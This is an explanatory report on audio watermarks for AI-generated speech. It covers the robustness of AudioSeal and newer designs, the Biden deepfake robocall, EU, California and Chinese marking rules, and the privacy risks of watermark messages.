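A louder watermark is the simplest remedy. Meta's production tests suggest that it helps against ordinary compression, but listeners are more likely to hear it. Wen and colleagues recommend training watermarks against a wider range of alterations, including those made by generative models. This would probably help with today's codecs, but new ones keep appearing, and developers cannot update the watermark in audio that people have already downloaded.

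XAttnMark, developed by Liu and colleagues at Dolby and Lehigh University, still adds a faint signal but changes how the detector reads the message. They report that it was the only watermark in their comparison to keep "non-trivial detection" after strong edits by generative models, which is progress, though a modest claim.

Other researchers have moved the watermark from the waveform into a neural network's internal representation of the audio. Kumara (2026) tested ten watermarks in *How Fragile Is Your Watermark?* and made AudioSeal's undetectable while keeping audio quality high. Four watermarks that use internal representations resisted removal.

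Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LambdaMark*, explain how one of these newer designs works:

1. An encoder turns the speech into a sequence of vectors that describe its content and general character.
2. The system shifts all of these vectors slightly in the same direction, which depends on the message.
3. A vocoder turns the shifted vectors back into audio.
4. To read the watermark, the system encodes the audio again, averages the vectors over time and looks for the shift.

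In theory, a codec or denoiser that preserves the speech should also preserve the shift, because the shift is part of how the vectors represent the speech. Li and colleagues report that under common distortions on LibriSpeech, LambdaMark was detected with 99.92% accuracy and 97.94% of its message bits were read correctly. It was also the only watermark in their comparison to survive every removal attack they tried, and it remained detectable in the output of speech models they had fine-tuned on watermarked recordings. These are the developers' own results, and AudioSeal also looked very robust until outsiders tested it with newer speech codecs.

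LambdaMark re-synthesizes the entire recording, so its sound quality depends on the vocoder, whereas AudioSeal leaves the original speech in place. That dependence on the vocoder may be acceptable for synthetic speech, which often comes out of one anyway. LambdaMark also cannot label individual samples the way AudioSeal does, because it averages over time and produces one result for each piece of audio.

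## AudioSeal in deepfake provenance policy

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which a cloned voice of President Joe Biden urged them not to vote in it. San Roman and colleagues cite this robocall as a reason for their work, and argue that AudioSeal could let platforms act on such fakes "long before they spread". AudioSeal itself was not yet public. For a watermark like it to have helped, four things would have had to go right:

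1. The service that made the voice adds a watermark.
2. The watermark survives the phone line.
3. Someone with a recording of the call runs the matching detector.
4. Someone acts on the result in time.

News reports traced the voice to ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company. Such a company generates speech on its own servers, so it can watermark every clip before the customer receives it. But the caller could instead have run an open speech model and skipped the watermarking step.

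A traditional phone call may preserve much of AudioSeal's watermark, because it carries sound between roughly 300 and 3,400 hertz and most of the watermark lies below 2,000. San Roman and colleagues did not test a phone call, but accuracy stayed at 100% after two similar edits, a band-pass filter and resampling. Mobile networks compress speech more heavily, which could do more damage. A voter who recorded the call by holding a second phone to the speaker would probably have lost the hidden message, judging by Wen and colleagues' re-recording test.

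Finding the right detector would have been harder, because a reporter with a voicemail recording doesn't know which company made the voice and has to try one company's detector after another. Each detector adds false alarms. If 100 companies each ran a detector with a false positive rate of one in a thousand, and the errors were independent, about 9.5% of unwatermarked recordings would set off at least one of them.

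There is also no platform between a robocall and the voter that could label the call or take it down. A positive result would have come after people had listened, which is much less useful than stopping the fake before it spreads. It could still have helped officials warn voters the same day, and the hidden message could have led investigators to the company, which could then have looked up the customer.

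Because all four steps must succeed, their chances multiply. If each works 80% of the time, the whole chain works 41% of the time, and a perfectly robust watermark would raise that only to 51%. If a fifth of cloned voices come from services that add a watermark, the chain cannot work more than 20% of the time, however good the watermark is. Getting more companies to use watermarks and making their detectors easy to find therefore matter at least as much as robustness.

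### Who watermarks audio

It is hard to establish whether Meta uses AudioSeal in its own products. In June 2024 it had no plans to, according to press coverage on Slashdot. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, write that Meta has since deployed AudioSeal in public AI products, and that it is the only watermark Meta has explicitly named for generated audio. They don't name any of the products, and their source is a page on the personal website of Pierre Fernandez, consulted in January 2026. Fernandez is well placed to know because he co-developed AudioSeal, but his website is not a company announcement.

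In a November 2025 article, Meta described an invisible watermark that it had put into production for video. The company uses such watermarks to detect AI-generated videos, find out who posted a video first and identify the tools that made it. The first version increased the data needed to stream a video by about 20%, and standard quality scores missed flaws that people could see. The article mentions audio only in a general definition of watermarking. The Meta team that tested audio watermarks for short videos that year was clearly interested in using them, but the test doesn't show that Meta launched them.

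In July 2026, Reinisch, Meta's head of public policy for Europe, announced in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (2026) that the company would sign the EU's voluntary code on marking AI-generated content. The announcement, Meta's latest statement on the subject, mentions a research demo that recognizes images made with Meta AI, but does not mention AudioSeal or audio. The European Commission's signatory list (2026), updated on 18 November, includes Meta among 103 signatories of the section for AI providers. Meta has therefore committed to watermarking the audio that its AI systems generate for the EU market, but has not publicly committed to using AudioSeal.

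Google's SynthID, a family of watermarks for several kinds of media, has been more widely adopted by other companies. ElevenLabs adopted it in June 2026. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) lists ElevenLabs as a partner alongside Apple, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI. If one detector can read all the partners' watermarks, a reporter checking a suspicious voicemail has fewer detectors to try. The music generator Suno announced watermarks in August 2026. Neither ElevenLabs nor Suno is on the Commission's list, although Resemble.ai, another voice-cloning company, is.

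AudioSeal could in principle play the same role, since any company can use it for free. But the public version's watermark is easy to forge, and each company that trains a private version has its own separate detector. Google can avoid this choice by running a private detector for its partners. As far as the public record shows, nobody offers an equivalent service for AudioSeal.

### What the law requires of audio

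Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to give synthetic audio, images, video and text a machine-readable mark that identifies them as artificial. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. From that date, as Jarovsky (2026) noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, providers that fail to comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

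Article 50(4) separately requires the organisations that use these systems to disclose deepfakes, including audio that imitates a real person and would falsely seem authentic. A robocaller who wants to deceive voters will ignore that duty, but the marking duty falls on the company that provides the voice, so it doesn't depend on the robocaller's honesty.

The EU AI Act does not prescribe a technique for marking AI-generated content. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which Meta signed, gives more detail. Companies may comply with the Act in other ways, but the European Commission says they must then convince national authorities, case by case, that their measures are adequate.

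For audio, the code normally requires both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. A company may use one technique alone only if it can prove that the technique performs at least as well as the two together. AudioSeal could supply the watermark, since the code expressly allows post-hoc watermarks, but it could not meet the code's standard alone. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, concludes that only C2PA currently satisfies the metadata requirement. C2PA is an open standard for attaching a signed record of origin to a file. The record can hold much more information than AudioSeal's 16 bits, and the signature exposes tampering, but re-encoding the file can strip the record. The watermark is meant to survive re-encoding because it is part of the sound.

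The code requires robustness to noise, filtering and compression, which AudioSeal mostly handles well, but also to noise removal, pitch shifting, time stretching, and playing a clip aloud and recording it again. AudioSeal has failed at least one independent test of each of the last four. These failures don't necessarily breach the code, because its requirements apply to all the layers together and only as far as is technically feasible. But metadata doesn't survive re-recording, because the new file contains only the sound.

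Bontcheva and colleagues also require companies to offer a free detector, which must be available to the general public if the public may encounter the content. A company can still follow San Roman and colleagues' advice to keep the detector's weights secret by running the detector as an online service. Showing which part of a recording is artificial, AudioSeal's main strength, is optional under the code.

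By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make it easier to find the right detector. They can adopt a common system that sends each query to the relevant detectors, build a joint detector, or add a publicly readable "signpost" to the content indicating which detector to use. This would address the reporter's problem with the voicemail, but a signpost would have to survive the phone line, so a common query system seems safer for calls.

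California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio from generative systems with more than a million monthly users. It requires a hidden disclosure of the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, either in the content or through a link to a permanent website. The disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" (quoted in Nemecek et al.), as far as technically feasible. Lawmakers moved the start date from January to August 2026 to match the EU's.

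AudioSeal's 16-bit message is too short to hold the provenance information that California requires. Even if a service used the message only to number its clips, it would run out after 65,536. AudioSeal could identify the model and leave the rest to signed metadata, but stripping the metadata would remove most of the required information. From January 2027, California will also require large platforms to check for provenance data that follows the specifications of an established standards body. No such body has adopted AudioSeal, so platforms won't have to check for its watermark.

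China's rules rely even less on watermarks. The Deep Synthesis Provisions, in force since January 2023, make providers of synthetic media services responsible for labelling and security. More detailed labelling measures followed in September 2025. They require an audible notice, either spoken or a recognizable sound pattern, for synthetic speech that might mislead people, and the file's metadata must identify the provider and mark the content as synthetic. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them, so AudioSeal satisfies neither the notice requirement nor the metadata requirement.

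### Marking first or standards first

The best argument for mandatory marking is that it would cover more AI-generated speech than voluntary commitments do. A company that watermarks its output voluntarily risks losing customers to competitors that don't, and a law removes that disadvantage. Such a law also reaches the commercial services that let people without technical skills clone a voice in minutes. If the robocaller did use ElevenLabs, a marking law would have applied to the company that generated the audio.

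Nemecek and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University want common standards and independent audits to back up such laws. They object that lawmakers demand "robust" watermarks without defining robustness, so a company can adopt a weak one and still claim to comply. They propose that a detector should find at least 90% of watermarked content after routine edits from a named benchmark, with a false positive rate of no more than 1%. For critical uses, the thresholds would be 95% and 0.1%. Accredited auditors would submit clips to the detector and observe the results, without needing to see its weights. To show why independent audits matter, the researchers cite Volkswagen's diesel engines, which passed the official laboratory test for years until outsiders measured their emissions on the road.

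They tested AudioSeal to illustrate the problem, using audio from AudioGen, a Meta model that generates sound effects. The first test used five ten-second clips of scenes such as a thunderstorm and an office, with AudioSeal's default threshold of 0.5. A larger test used 500 watermarked and 500 unwatermarked clips, with the threshold set at 0.127 so that about 1% of unedited, unwatermarked clips would exceed it. Both tests used white noise 10 decibels quieter than the audio, and a 25% increase in speed.

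| Test | Threshold | Detected, unedited | Detected with noise | Detected at higher speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 clips | 0.5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 500 clips | 0.127 | 100% | 93.4% | 2.8% |

Nemecek and colleagues attribute the different results for noise mainly to the threshold. The threshold can't be the whole explanation, because three of the four clips that failed at 0.5 also scored below 0.127. If the true detection rate were 93.4%, three or more such failures in five clips would happen only about once in 400 tries. The type of sound may matter. Only the thunderstorm clip passed, while the failures included footsteps and typing, which presumably have quiet stretches where the noise can mask AudioSeal's watermark.

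The speed result is more worrying. After the speed increase, the detector flagged 3.2% of the unwatermarked clips and 2.8% of the watermarked ones, so it could not distinguish them at that threshold. This is closer to the low detection rate that O'Reilly and colleagues found after speed changes than to the 99% accuracy that San Roman and colleagues reported for the same increase. The sound effects probably didn't cause the failure, because San Roman and colleagues got very similar results on AudioGen's output and on speech.

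These results support the call for standards. The same watermark looked fragile or robust to noise depending on the clips and the threshold, so a company could choose whichever test suited it. Under the proposed 90% rule, AudioSeal would pass the larger noise test and clearly fail the speed test. Meta's image and video watermarks passed every edit in the same study, so the rule isn't impossibly strict.

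The drawback is how long this would take. Nemecek and colleagues think standards bodies could agree on provisional benchmarks within a year, but enforcement in high-risk areas would take two to four. If marking had to wait for that, cloned voices could remain unmarked through the 2028 US presidential election. The EU instead requires marking now and lets companies use internal tests until common benchmarks exist. That seems the better order, because tests can be improved later but nobody can watermark a fake that is already circulating. For now, though, the public has to take companies' word for how well their watermarks work.

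### Honest users and determined deceivers

A more basic objection is that marking burdens honest users while deceivers avoid it. A platform might label messages as artificial when they come from a person who has lost their voice and speaks through a synthesizer. A fraudster can run an open model and leave no watermark. People may also come to trust unlabelled content. Nemecek and colleagues cite an experiment in which warnings on some false headlines made readers more likely to believe the headlines without warnings.

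They answer that false confidence comes from weak, unaudited watermarks. This is only partly convincing, since even a perfect watermark can't help identify speech whose maker never added it. The law cannot fully solve this problem either. The AI Act's exemption for open-source software does not extend to Article 50, so the developers of open speech systems still have to mark their output, but they can't control what users do with a downloaded copy. The final EU code encourages but does not require developers to build watermarks into the models themselves, which would be harder to skip than a separate step like AudioSeal. In response to an earlier draft, WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works on video evidence, had asked for stronger rules on open-weight models.

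The objection is a strong reason not to treat unmarked audio as genuine, but a weaker reason not to mark audio. Many deceivers will use whatever service is most convenient, and an inaudible watermark does little harm to honest users as long as it reveals only that a machine made the speech.

San Roman and colleagues warn that governments could use watermarks to monitor dissidents, and companies could use them to identify whistleblowers. They also worry that platforms could enforce copyright on users' own content, and that detection could make people more sceptical of all digital media. The danger to whistleblowers comes from the watermark's hidden message, which the researchers suggest using to tell apart users as well as models. If someone disguised their voice with a synthetic one to speak anonymously, the audio could then contain their account number. AudioSeal also makes attribution errors,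 and a wrong match would put the wrong person under suspicion.

The European Commission's guidelines, as PPC Land reports, treat marking as a way to show that content is artificial, not who created it, and advise against processing information about the creator to mark content. Nemecek and colleagues would likewise limit basic certification to watermarks that identify a provider or model, and require a separate legal basis for tracing individuals.

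Signed metadata can expose people too. WITNESS complained that the draft code addressed privacy for watermarks but not for metadata, for which WITNESS considered general data protection law too vague. The final version tells companies to keep privacy-sensitive details out of the metadata unless they are strictly necessary or the user asks for them. Detectors need similar limits, since a journalist who uploads a leaked recording to check it reveals that they have it. The code requires companies to delete uploaded content immediately after checking it, but allows them to keep minimal traffic logs for a limited time for security. For a sensitive source, it would be safer to use a detector that runs on the journalist's own computer, as AudioSeal's public version does.
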